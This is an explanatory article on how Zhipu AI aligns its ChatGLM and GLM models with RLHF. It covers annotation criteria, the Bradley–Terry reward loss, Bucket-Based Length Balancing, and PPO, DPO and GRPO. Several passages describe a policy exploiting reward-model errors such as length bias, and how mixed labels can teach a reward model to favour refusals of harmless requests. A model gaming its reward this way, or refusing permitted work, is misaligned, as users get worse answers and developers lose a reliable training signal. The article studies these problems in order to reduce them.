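# How Zhipu AI trains its ChatGLM and GLM models on human preferences

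## Zhipu's models, its published accounts and how RLHF works

Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Since 2024 it has published papers on how it trains these models to give the kind of answers people want, a process called alignment. The central technique in the early papers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict those choices. They then train the chat model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

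### The company and its models

Zhipu grew out of research by the Knowledge Engineering Group in Tsinghua University's computer science department, according to Beijing Fabu's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026), a notice on the city government's English site. The company is now publicly listed but remains closely tied to Tsinghua. Its main technical papers carry both names, and Zhenyu Hou, first author of its RLHF paper, lists both affiliations.

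GLM stands for General Language Model, a design in which a network learns by filling in blanks in text. The team released GLM-10B in 2021 and GLM-130B in August 2022; the numbers give the count of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, in billions. Both models predicted text but were not yet assistants. Zeng, Xu and colleagues write in *ChatGLM* (2024) that the arrival of ChatGPT further motivated the team to turn its base models into ones that could hold a conversation. ChatGLM-130B went online at chatglm.cn on 14 March 2023. On the same day the company released the weights of ChatGLM-6B, a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, which attracted far more attention than the team had anticipated.

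"ChatGLM" meant both a free chat service and the models that ran it. ChatGLM2-6B followed in June 2023 and ChatGLM3-6B in October. With GLM-4, which became available on 16 January 2024, the flagship models took the name GLM, while the service remained ChatGLM. The GLM-4 report, however, uses ChatGLM for the whole family of models.

The models then grew quickly. The GLM-4.5 Team's report, *GLM-4.5* (August 2025), describes a mixture-of-experts model with 355 billion parameters, of which only 32 billion are active for any given piece of text. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, with 40 billion active. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.1* dates its release to 11 February 2026.

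Most releases since then have been updates to GLM-5. TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026) describes GLM-5.1, released in April, as a refinement of GLM-5's post-training, the training stages after a model has learned to predict text. GLM-5.2 became available on 13 June, according to Shen's *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* dates the release of GLM-5.3 to 14 August.

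GLM-5.4 is Zhipu's newest model. It reached subscribers to the company's coding service on 23 November 2026, and IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) reported that outside developers could call it from 2 December. 赵 (2026) still described it as the flagship on 4 December in *智谱GLM-5.4上线国家超算互联网*. In *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, 吕 (2026) reported that management expected to launch its successor, GLM-5.5, in December with about 3 trillion parameters.

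### How RLHF works

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a clear and answerable prompt, in which a user wants help planning a three-day trip to Beijing on a budget of under 5,000. This one request is enough to illustrate the whole procedure.

Pre-training uses trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) to teach a model to predict which token is likely to come next. Given the Beijing request, a model with only this training might continue with a second traveller's question, because that often follows the first on a web forum. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to answer the request instead. People write good answers to many prompts, and training adjusts the model until it assigns a high probability to each successive token of those answers. The resulting SFT model will respond to the request with an itinerary. Hou and colleagues regard this model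 as only a preliminary result, since it follows instructions but may not do so helpfully or safely.

More SFT would help, but people have to write the answers, and as models improve, the writers need to be more skilled and cost more. RLHF relies on the fact that judging answers is easier than writing them. Most people could not draft an excellent Beijing itinerary, but they can usually tell which of two is better.

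Suppose the SFT model produces two itineraries. One covers the Forbidden City, the Great Wall and the Summer Palace, lists a price for each item and totals 4,600. The other is longer and more elegant, but recommends a hotel that would use up the whole budget. An annotator following guidelines on helpfulness and safety picks the cheaper plan. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make a preference pair.

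Zhipu then uses many such pairs to train a reward model. It starts from the SFT model and trains it to give any answer a single score, so that the answer the annotator preferred scores higher than the one they rejected. Only the gap between the scores is meaningful, because the annotator chooses between two answers without rating how good either is. Scores of 3 and 1 fit that choice exactly as well as scores of 103 and 101, so an absolute score from such a model is hard to interpret.

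Once trained, the reward model can score any number of itineraries that no annotator has seen, which makes the method practical. But from here on, training optimizes for a prediction of what people would choose, and that prediction can be wrong. If annotators happened to prefer longer answers in most of the pairs, the reward model may have learned to reward length.

The next step trains the chat model itself, which is called the policy in this role and starts as another copy of the SFT model. The policy writes an itinerary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Over many prompts, the policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it overrates.

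The KL penalty is meant to limit this. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The training program compares each answer's probability under the policy with its probability under the SFT model, and deducts more from the reward as the difference grows. Suppose adding five paragraphs of travel tips raises the policy's score on nearly any question about a city. The SFT model would seldom write those paragraphs, so the deduction reduces the gain. Hou and colleagues justify the penalty by noting that the reward only approximates human preference and could be inaccurate. They add that the penalty helps keep training stable.

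However, the penalty measures only distance from the SFT model, so it penalizes a real improvement as heavily as a response that exploits the reward model's errors, if the SFT model was equally unlikely to produce either. Developers have to make the penalty strong enough to limit this exploitation but weak enough to let the policy change meaningfully.

### PPO, DPO and GRPO

Three algorithms for this last step recur in Zhipu's papers, and they differ mainly in where the answers come from and what each answer is compared with.

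Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains the policy on answers it has just generated. The policy generates a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy by a limited amount before the next batch. Another network, the critic, predicts the score, and an answer counts as good or bad depending on whether it beats that prediction. Because the answers are always fresh, the feedback applies to the policy's current mistakes rather than those of an earlier version. However, training is complicated because it has to alternate between generating text and updating the policy.

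Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes that loop. It trains the policy on stored preference pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It measures this change against the SFT model, a comparison that serves a similar purpose to the KL penalty. In its original form, DPO needs no reward model, but Zhipu trained one and used it to pair answers with different scores, so the team could build training data without sending every new pair to an annotator. Hou and colleagues found DPO flexible and effective, but expected PPO to do better in general because DPO never generates new answers during training.

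Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) generates new answers during training, as PPO does, but doesn't use a critic. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average. If four itineraries score 1, 2, 2 and 7, the average is 3. Training then pushes the policy towards the itinerary that scored 7 and away from the other three, most strongly from the one that scored 1. If all four score the same, there is nothing to learn from that prompt.

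None of these algorithms that learn from scores needs the scores to come from people. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or test a piece of code, and the result can serve as the reward. Much of the reinforcement learning in GLM-4.5 works this way, so "reinforcement learning" in a recent Zhipu report often has little to do with human preferences. For the 2025 model's reasoning tasks, the team used GRPO without the KL term, a safeguard that was standard in the 2024 paper. Its absence is less of a concern here because it is harder for a model to exploit a program that checks answers than a reward model that predicts what people will prefer.

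### What Zhipu has published

*ChatGLM-RLHF*, from April 2024, is by far the most complete account. It covers the collection of preferences, the reward model and the training of the policy, with a formula for each training objective. It also gives the number of human comparisons (221,866), the reward model's accuracy, and side-by-side results for PPO and DPO, which are figures that companies often don't publish. It reports some things that went wrong, too. The models trained this way served users at chatglm.cn and in Zhipu's mobile apps, so the paper describes a production system. However, the models are now old. The experiments used versions with 6 and 32 billion parameters, and the larger one's version number, 2310, presumably stands for October 2023.

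The GLM-4 report of June 2024 surveys the whole model family, with about a page each on alignment and safety. Zeng and colleagues attribute most of the alignment to SFT and describe RLHF as a way to reduce remaining problems, including unnecessary refusals, unsafe answers, mixtures of Chinese and English, and incoherence over several turns of conversation. They say the developers wrote most of the training examples for the first generation themselves, while later models used both in-house annotation and proprietary data acquired from third parties. The alignment passage doesn't include dataset sizes or training settings.

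The report lists ChatGLM-RLHF among the techniques that went into GLM-4, which is the best reason for thinking that the detailed 2024 paper tells us something about the larger model too. It is unclear how closely the two recipes match. The same list includes Self-Contrast, a method in which the model generates its own bad examples, so Zhipu was already looking for ways to avoid paying for human preferences.

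*GLM-4.5* outlines the training process clearly but gives few numbers. The team trained separate expert models for reasoning, agent tasks (jobs in which the model uses tools over many steps) and general chat, then trained one model on the experts' outputs. A final stage called General RL combines human preferences with automatic rules and evaluations by other language models. The report gives the size of one prompt set in that stage, roughly 5,000 prompts, but not the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model or the reward model's accuracy, both of which the 2024 paper reported. The training curves in the chapter on reasoning come from a smaller experimental model, not from GLM-4.5 itself.

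*GLM-5* (February 2026) is the latest technical report in the series. In its main comparison, GLM-5 improved on GLM-4.7 by about 20% on average across eight benchmarks of agentic work, reasoning and coding, none of which measures people's preferences between answers.

All four documents are the developer's own descriptions of its work. Zhipu's staff and their Tsinghua colleagues chose what to measure and publish, and some of the most relevant results, such as the human evaluation in the 2024 paper, rest on internal test sets. Outsiders can check some of the company's claims because it has released the weights of many models. One of them, GLM-4-9B, went through the same post-training pipeline, with the same data, as the May 2024 version of GLM-4. Anyone can download it and test how it behaves, but it is harder to infer the annotators' choices or the reward model's errors from that behaviour.

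As of early December 2026, no technical report covers the post-training of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 or GLM-5.4. Z.ai's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists a blog post on GLM-5.2 but only one technical report, for GLM-5. When GLM-5.4 came out in November, TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) noted that the company had not yet published a full technical introduction.

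Zhipu's model card *GLM-5.3* attributes all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, since the two share a base model. As Zhipu scaled up post-training, the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company expected, and its results on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled. The card refers readers to the GLM-5 paper for a technical report, but that paper came out six months before GLM-5.3.

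## Collecting human preferences

A reward model learns only from the comparisons in its training data, so its scores depend on which requests Zhipu selected, which answers the annotators saw and what instructions they followed.

### From a request to a preference pair

Hou and colleagues chose prompts to reflect what people ask for in real applications, although they don't say whether any came from ChatGLM users. They drew up a taxonomy of the intentions behind prompts and made sure that every category contained enough prompts. Otherwise, a few common kinds of request could dominate the data, leaving the reward model with hardly any comparisons for others, such as role-play.

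Later work by an overlapping team gives some support for putting variety first. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with as many as 40 solutions each. For a training set of a given size, having more questions helped more than having more solutions per question. But a mathematics solution is right or wrong, so the result may not apply to matters of preference, such as a choice between travel plans.

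In the ChatGLM-RLHF system, a quality classifier then scored each prompt on three criteria: whether its intention was clear, ambiguous or totally unclear; whether its meaning was clear, guessable or incomprehensible; and whether a model could answer it. The Beijing request meets all three criteria. "The gentleman attended the meeting, dressed in formal attire" has a clear meaning, but it isn't obvious what the user wants done with the sentence. "Christmas, Reindeer, Christmas Tree" lacks a clear meaning. A request for tomorrow's winning lottery number is easy to understand, but no model can answer it. The team kept only clear, answerable prompts and used simple rules to remove uninformative ones, such as those that were too short.

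The filter saves annotators from comparing useless answers to useless prompts, but real users do send vague and impossible requests. A good assistant would ask what to do with the sentence about the gentleman, and would tell the lottery player that nobody knows the number. If the filter works as intended, annotators rarely compare good and bad responses to such requests. The policy is also rarely trained on them during reinforcement learning, since the same filter selects its prompts. The model would have to learn to handle them mostly from SFT.

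Annotators compare two answers to each remaining prompt. Hou and colleagues say in their introduction that both answers came from the SFT model, but their detailed description mentions various chat models and sampling strategies (settings that control how randomly each token is chosen). The detailed description fits their aim of training a reward model that can assess diverse answers. If every itinerary came from one model at one setting, most would probably share the same faults, and annotators would have few chances to penalize them.

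Once annotators had made their choices, the team removed ties, which have no winner for the reward model to learn from, and cycles. Suppose people compare three Beijing itineraries, two at a time:

- They prefer A to B, because B goes over budget.
- They prefer B to C, because C leaves out the Great Wall.
- They prefer C to A, because A has the user visiting the Forbidden City on a day when it is closed.

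Each choice in a cycle is sensible by itself. But a reward model gives every answer a single score, and no scores can satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), because A would have to score higher than itself. Discarding cycles makes the data consistent, but it may also remove evidence that people are switching criteria from one pair to the next. Hou and colleagues don't report how many comparisons they removed, or whether they dropped whole cycles or just one comparison from each.

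The 221,866 comparisons used to train the reward model come from conversations averaging 2.4 turns. On average, the earlier conversation is 314.1 tokens long, the current prompt 104.1 and each of the two responses 267.7, so annotators had to read about 950 tokens per comparison. The published statistics don't break the comparisons down by task or language, or include how many involved safety.

### The criteria

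Under the ChatGLM-RLHF guidelines, annotators consider helpfulness and safety. A helpful answer fulfils every requirement of the prompt, gives accurate and valuable information, and is logically consistent. It must also be fluent, so grammatical errors and unexpected mixing of Chinese and English count against it. A safe answer avoids harmful or toxic content and content that could provoke controversy.

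For the Beijing request, anyone can see that a plan covers two days instead of three, or add up the prices and find that they exceed 5,000. Accuracy is harder to judge, because a plan can meet the budget by quoting wrong ticket prices. Hou and colleagues don't say whether annotators looked up such facts or how long they had for each pair. An annotator in a hurry might well prefer a confident answer that is wrong. The labels also reflect people's general preference for longer, well-structured answers, whatever the guidelines say.

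"Controversy" is the vaguest of the criteria. An accurate and courteous answer about a disputed historical event could still cause controversy, and under this wording an evasive answer might count as safer. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a project that collected labels for safety training, reports a similar difficulty: annotators disagreed markedly over how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control and the legalization of marijuana.

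In China the word "safety" also has an official political meaning. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft national standard for labelling generative AI training data. According to CSET's introduction, the draft's concept of safety includes physical safety and preventing disinformation, but also censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and content that shows China in an unflattering light. The authorities issued the final standard in April 2025, a year after the ChatGLM-RLHF paper, so it isn't evidence of what Zhipu told its annotators at the time, but Chinese developers might now have to interpret "safety" this broadly.

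### One label for two aims

The annotator weighs helpfulness and safety, then decides which answer is better overall. Hou and colleagues train the reward model only on this overall preference, reasoning that it will reflect both criteria because the annotator considered both.

It does, but the label doesn't show how much each one counted. Suppose a user says they forgot the passcode to an old phone and asks how to get past the lock screen. Answer A gives steps that work, and Answer B refuses because the phone might be stolen. An annotator worried about theft picks B. The table shows that choice alongside two others.

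| The two answers | More helpful | Safer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unlocks the phone; B refuses | A | B | B is better |
| Both plan the Beijing trip; A exceeds the budget | B | Equal | B is better |
| A insults the user; B answers the question | B | B | B is better |

All three pairs train the reward model to score B higher. In the first pair, B is no use to an honest owner. With enough pairs like it, the reward model could learn to score refusals highly in general, even when the request is harmless.

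The single label also mixes up disagreement over how to weigh helpfulness against safety with disagreement over which answer is better written. Suppose two annotators agree that A is three points more helpful and B is two points safer. One gives the two qualities equal weight and chooses A. The other counts safety double and chooses B, by four points to three. Their labels contradict each other, although they differ only on the trade-off. If 60% of annotators choose B, the reward model will learn a small gap in B's favour. It would learn the same gap from two harmless answers if 60% of annotators found B slightly better written. Zhipu could fix the problem in the phone example with a clearer rule on risky requests, but there may be nothing to fix when annotators differ over the writing.

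Such contradictions can blur the scores and also lead reward models to learn irrelevant cues. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on curating preference data, reward models tended to learn cues such as text formatting when their training data mixed pairs with opposite preferences.

For the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety, each with its own guidelines, and trained a reward model on each set. Annotators comparing answers for safety also labelled whether each answer was safe, which a single preference label cannot record. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. Of the remaining safety pairs, 18% had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, 47% had two safe answers and 35% had two unsafe ones.

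During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score if developers had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score fell below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. If the phone request were tagged as risky, the refusal would probably score higher, however useful the other answer was. Developers still have to trade helpfulness against safety, but they can see the trade-off in a formula and change it without having the data labeled again.

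Meta's figures give this design limited support. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model predicted people's choices 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety set, the safety model led by much less, 64.5% to 62.8%. These results don't show how well a single model trained on merged labels would have done. The 0.15 threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers in Meta's test.

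*Safe RLHF* (2023) made a more direct comparison by having crowdworkers label answers from the first round of training in two ways. When the workers judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When they gave one overall preference, as Zhipu's annotators do, they agreed 61.65% of the time. In spot checks, the researchers' approval rate was at least 90% for the separate labels but below 80% for the overall ones. A model trained on the overall labels became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of a model trained on the separate labels.

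This is the best evidence against Zhipu's choice, with two qualifications. Most prompts in that first round came from safety datasets, where helpfulness and safety conflict far more often than in ordinary conversation. The separate-label version also used a different training method, which adjusted the weight on safety during training, so the labels may not explain the whole difference in harmlessness. The training method can't explain the gap in agreement, because the researchers measured that before any training.

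There is still a good case for using a single label. Users receive whole answers, and a person reading one in context can see that a risk is trivial or a refusal is absurd, which a fixed threshold might miss. One judgement should also cost less than two, and reinforcement learning ultimately needs a single number. The approach works best when the annotator has a good option. If a third answer to the phone question explained how to recover the device through the manufacturer with proof of purchase, it could beat both A and B, and there would be little trade-off for the label to hide.

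Developers have not settled on one approach. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) still describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, both built on Meta's Llama 3. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a compromise that adds little work. Its 16 annotators made one overall choice between two research reports and had to write down their main reason. The researchers used these reasons only for auditing. Even so, a note such as "B refused a risky request" would distinguish the first row of the table from the second.

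### From ChatGLM to GLM-4.5

Developers wrote most of the SFT examples for Zhipu's first chat models, so a small group of engineers largely decided what a good reply looked like. They didn't need a formal definition of helpfulness, but a company needs written criteria once it hires other people to judge replies or buys data from outside, as Zhipu did for later models.

For these models, Zeng and colleagues report that annotators scored responses on safety, factuality, relevance, helpfulness and human preferences. The list is more detailed than the one in the ChatGLM-RLHF paper and makes factuality a separate criterion. Including "human preferences" is rather odd, because the other four dimensions are presumably reasons for preferring an answer, but it may stand for an overall verdict. Zeng and colleagues don't explain how they used the scores in training, so it is unclear whether GLM-4's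 reward model used the separate dimensions.

By 2025 the published criteria had changed again. Annotators for *GLM-4.5* compared responses and still gave a single overall preference, based on several dimensions such as instruction following, safety and factual correctness. Fluency is not among the examples listed, and Zhipu now trains against language mixing in a separate step. Human labels also matter less than before because they are now only one of several sources of reward.

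China's final annotation standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), came into force in November 2025, after GLM-4.5's release. It has separate sections on verifying functional labels and safety labels. This may make it harder for developers to record only one judgement that merges the two, though it doesn't require them to train two reward models.

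### What Zhipu has not disclosed

Zhipu has published almost nothing about its annotators. The GLM-4 report thanks them, but none of the three papers gives their number, background, training or pay. This matters because Hou and colleagues call the reward model a proxy for what "an average human user would favor". Annotators can instead apply the designers' own judgement on a larger scale, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls "extension". Its main example is InstructGPT, for which OpenAI screened out most candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. If Zhipu selected annotators similarly, its labels would reflect company policy more than average users' preferences.

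The full guidelines are also unpublished. The criteria above are a few sentences long and don't cover what an annotator should do about the locked phone. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes unpublished guidelines as a general problem with commercial RLHF, since outsiders can't check whether a model behaves as the annotators' instructions intended. The *BeaverTails* team, by contrast, named its labelling contractor and published its guidelines.

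The most useful missing figure is how often Zhipu's annotators agreed with each other. Even one person's choices can change over time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use what they remember about a user, had ten people repeat some of their comparisons three days later, and they preferred the same answer only 68.0% of the time.

Agreement between annotators limits how accurate any reward model can appear. Suppose every pair is equally contentious and two annotators agree 61.65% of the time, the rate for overall preferences in *Safe RLHF*. Each annotator then sides with the majority about 74% of the time, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match only about 74% of the labels. At 69% agreement, it would match about 81%. Without Zhipu's own agreement rate, it is hard to tell whether a reward model's errors come from the model or from the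 labels. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Zhipu's researchers found that a smaller reward model produced better results than a larger one on a test of Chinese chat, and suggested that the larger model had fitted noise in the preference data.

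## Training the reward model and reducing its bias toward long answers

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), developers usually convert a language model into a reward model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, which is meaningless at first.

### From choices to scores

To give it meaning, Hou and colleagues calculate a loss for each preference pair, a number that training tries to reduce:

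loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score and log is the natural logarithm. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which is the model's estimate of the probability that the annotator would make this choice. Equal scores give 50%, and the estimate approaches 100% as the preferred answer's score rises further above the other's. This is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons.

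Suppose the reward model gives the Beijing itinerary that fits the budget a score of 3 and the one that exceeds it a score of 1. The gap is 2, σ(2) is about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. In another pair, the annotator's choice scores 1 and the rejected answer scores 2, so the gap is −1, σ(−1) is about 0.27, and the loss is about 1.31, ten times as large. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.12 for the correctly ordered pair and 0.73 for the other. Pairs that the model gets wrong therefore have the most influence on training. A mislabeled pair can have the same influence, because the model is corrected for disagreeing with the label even when the label is wrong.

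The formula also treats a narrow choice and an obvious one alike, because Zhipu's labels record only which answer won. For *Llama 2*, Meta's annotators rated how much better the winner was on a four-point scale. Meta's loss subtracts a margin from the gap between the two answers' scores, and the margin is larger for stronger preferences. With a margin of 1, a gap of 2 counts as only 1, so the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31 and training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta found that the margin made its helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs of clearly different answers.

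### Keeping the scores near zero

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine their overall level. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this level can even differ from prompt to prompt. Every Beijing itinerary could score around 40 and every poem about autumn around −10, putting the best poem far below the worst itinerary, without changing the loss.

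Hou and colleagues saw the distribution of scores swing widely during training, and took this as a sign of instability. They added a second term to the loss:

r(x, preferred)² + r(x, rejected)²

The new term adds 20,810 to the loss for scores of 103 and 101, 10 for scores of 3 and 1, and 2 for scores of 1 and −1. The original loss is the same for all three pairs because the scores in each differ by 2, but the new term is smallest for the pair centred on zero. Adding it amounts to assuming that scores follow a bell curve with a mean of zero.

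The added term also shrinks the gaps between scores, because it is smallest when both scores are 0. The size of this effect depends on the term's weight relative to the original loss, which Hou and colleagues don't report. For a single pair, a weight of 1 makes the total loss lowest at a gap of about 0.4, where the model assigns a probability of only 60% to the annotator's choice. With a weight of 0.01, the best gap is about 3.4 and the probability is 97%.

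The size of the gaps between rewards matters during reinforcement learning, because training balances the reward against the KL penalty. Lamparth and colleagues point out that halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Two reward models can therefore train different policies even if they rank every pair of answers identically.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a milder alternative, which is optional in the training library TRL. It penalizes scores only when their average differs from zero. For scores of 10 and −10, Zhipu's term would add 200 to the loss, while this one would add nothing.

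Even with the extra term, Hou and colleagues found that scores differed widely between tasks such as creative writing and mathematics. They dealt with this later, during PPO, by subtracting a reference reward.

### Bucket-Based Length Balancing

A reward model can reduce its loss by learning anything that helps to predict the annotators' choices. Length is an obvious candidate, since people tend to prefer longer answers and it is much easier to learn than whether an itinerary's prices add up. Zhipu tried to remove this shortcut from the training data with a method it calls Bucket-Based Length Balancing:

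1. Count the tokens in both answers of each pair and calculate the difference, ignoring which answer is longer.
2. Group pairs with similar differences into buckets. One bucket might hold all pairs whose answers differ by 100 to 119 tokens.
3. Within each bucket, equalize the number of pairs in which the longer answer won and the number in which the shorter one won.

Take an invented bucket of 1,000 pairs. The longer answer won 700 times and the shorter one 300 times, so a model that always picks the longer answer is right 70% of the time. Dropping 400 of the longer answers' wins leaves this:

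| Invented bucket | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won | Accuracy of "pick the longer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before balancing | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| After balancing | 300 | 300 | 50% |

The rule now does no better than chance on these pairs, so the model has to learn some other difference between good and bad answers to reduce its loss.

The buckets are necessary because length can still predict the winner when longer and shorter answers win equally often overall. Suppose the shorter answer wins 700 of 1,000 comparisons when the lengths are close, and the longer one wins 700 of 1,000 when they are far apart. Each side has 1,000 wins in total, but a model could still do well by favouring much longer answers and marking down slightly longer ones. Balancing each bucket separately prevents this.

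Hou and colleagues say that narrower buckets reduce the bias more effectively, but they don't give the width they used. Width matters because the loss depends on the size of the gap between the two scores, as well as on which answer scores higher. For example, a wide bucket might contain 300 pairs in which the longer answer won and 300 in which it lost, with an average length difference of 150 tokens in the first group and only 50 in the second. Always picking the longer answer would be right exactly half the time. But if the model added a tiny bonus to the score for every token, the preferred answer's score would rise relative to the rejected one's by an average of 150 bonuses in the first group and fall by only 50 in the second. The average loss would drop, so the model would still learn to reward length. In a narrow bucket, the two length differences are almost equal, so this incentive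 nearly disappears.

Narrow buckets hold fewer pairs, so balancing discards a larger share of them. Even if people had no preference for length, chance would make the two sides unequal. Balancing would discard about 2.5% of the pairs on average in a bucket of 1,000, but about 25% in a bucket of 10.

### What balancing costs and what it misses

Hou and colleagues don't say whether they dropped the surplus pairs or balanced the buckets some other way, such as by repeating the rarer kind. Dropping pairs is simple but wastes human labels. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the longer answer won between 55.7% and 63.1% of the time in three preference datasets. If the longer answer won 60% of the time in each of Zhipu's buckets, dropping the surplus would remove a fifth of the data. It is also unclear whether Zhipu counted its comparisons before or after balancing.

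Some of the discarded labels would have been sound. An itinerary that covers all three days will usually be longer than one that covers two, and people are right to prefer it. Balancing makes such pairs rarer, but many remain, so the reward model can still learn that completeness is good. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same difficulty with their own method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They doubt that human preferences are entirely independent of length, since thorough answers tend to be long and some users ask for more detail.

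*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models with a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong answer to the same mathematics question. The model should not score the wrong answer above a correct one just because of its length. This is a more sensible target than complete neutrality toward length.

Zhipu also doesn't separate its buckets by task. Suppose a bucket contains 500 requests for stories, where the longer answer won 400 times, and 500 factual questions, where the shorter one won 400 times. The bucket is already balanced, so the method changes nothing. The reward model can still learn to favour long stories and short factual answers, which may or may not be what users want in a particular case.

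The method measures only length in tokens, so it also doesn't correct for a bias toward formatting. If annotators prefer headings and numbered lists, the reward model can still learn to favor them from pairs of equally long answers. Removing length as a cue might even make the model rely more on formatting to predict the labels.

### Evidence from a similar method

The ChatGLM-RLHF paper does not compare a reward model trained with balancing to one trained without it, so the effect of Zhipu's method is unmeasured. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not entirely eliminate the bias toward long answers.

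The closest substitute is an experiment by Singhal and colleagues, whose paper Hou and colleagues cite. Six months before the ChatGLM-RLHF paper, they balanced pairs in almost the same way, using bins 10 tokens wide and dropping the surplus. They trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama, then measured how often each model agreed with the labels and how strongly its scores correlated with length, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

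| Preference data | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, balanced | Length correlation, standard | Length correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to general questions) | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD (machine-labelled conversations) | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT and Stack Exchange, the correlation nearly disappeared. The WebGPT model also lost most of its ability to predict preferences, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. The Stack Exchange model kept a useful accuracy of 61.9%. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer had won in most of the pairs on which their models were most confident, and that the models learned little from the other pairs. They suspect that a small number of easy pairs dominates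 training, even after balancing.

The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. Some of it is desirable, because a reward model that no longer relies on length loses the accuracy it gained that way, but some may be due to the smaller training sets.

Singhal and colleagues then used the balanced reward models for PPO. On Stack Exchange, the average answer fell from 257 tokens with the standard reward model to 148, and a simulated panel of annotators preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the average fell from 94 tokens to 82, but the panel preferred the shorter answers only 44% of the time. These results don't transfer directly to Zhipu, which had more human comparisons, larger models and a focus on Chinese, but they make it risky to assume that Zhipu's balancing worked.

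### How often the reward model matched people

Hou and colleagues tested their reward models on an internal set of comparisons with carefully checked labels. They measured how often the models gave the higher score to the answer that people preferred, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Reward model | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 64% | 59% |
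| ChatGLM-32B | 68% | 65% |
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Not given | About 61% |
| Llama 2, 70B | Not given | About 64% |

The Llama 2 figures come from Meta's own test data. Hou and colleagues consider them comparable, but accuracy depends heavily on which pairs a test contains. On Meta's safety test, its safety model was right 94.3% of the time when the annotator had found one answer significantly better, but only 55.3% when the two were nearly tied. The corresponding figures for its helpfulness model on the helpfulness test were 80.7% and 54.7%. Changing the share of nearly tied pairs could therefore raise or lower a model's accuracy by many points. Zhipu doesn't break down its results by how close the answers were, so the one-point difference between its best model and Meta's is weak evidence that either is better.

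An accuracy of 65% was nevertheless ordinary for the time. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tested several publicly available reward models on human preferences. When the two answers were similar, the models scored between 57% and 63%. Nemotron-4-340B, by far the largest of them, scored lowest.

Going from 6 to 32 billion parameters improved accuracy by six points. Hou and colleagues conclude that larger models bring only marginal gains, but that seems too strong. Chance accuracy is 50% and disagreement between annotators makes 100% unattainable, so six points is a considerable improvement. Meta compared more model sizes and growing amounts of data, and found that accuracy had not yet levelled off.

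A more serious problem is that accuracy alone doesn't show what the model has learned. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained six reward models on a public set of conversations. Always picking the longer answer would have been right 59.78% of the time on their test set, and the trained models scored 56% to 64%. The researchers then removed the questions by replacing every prompt with the words "empty prompt", and accuracy hardly changed, at 58% to 65%.

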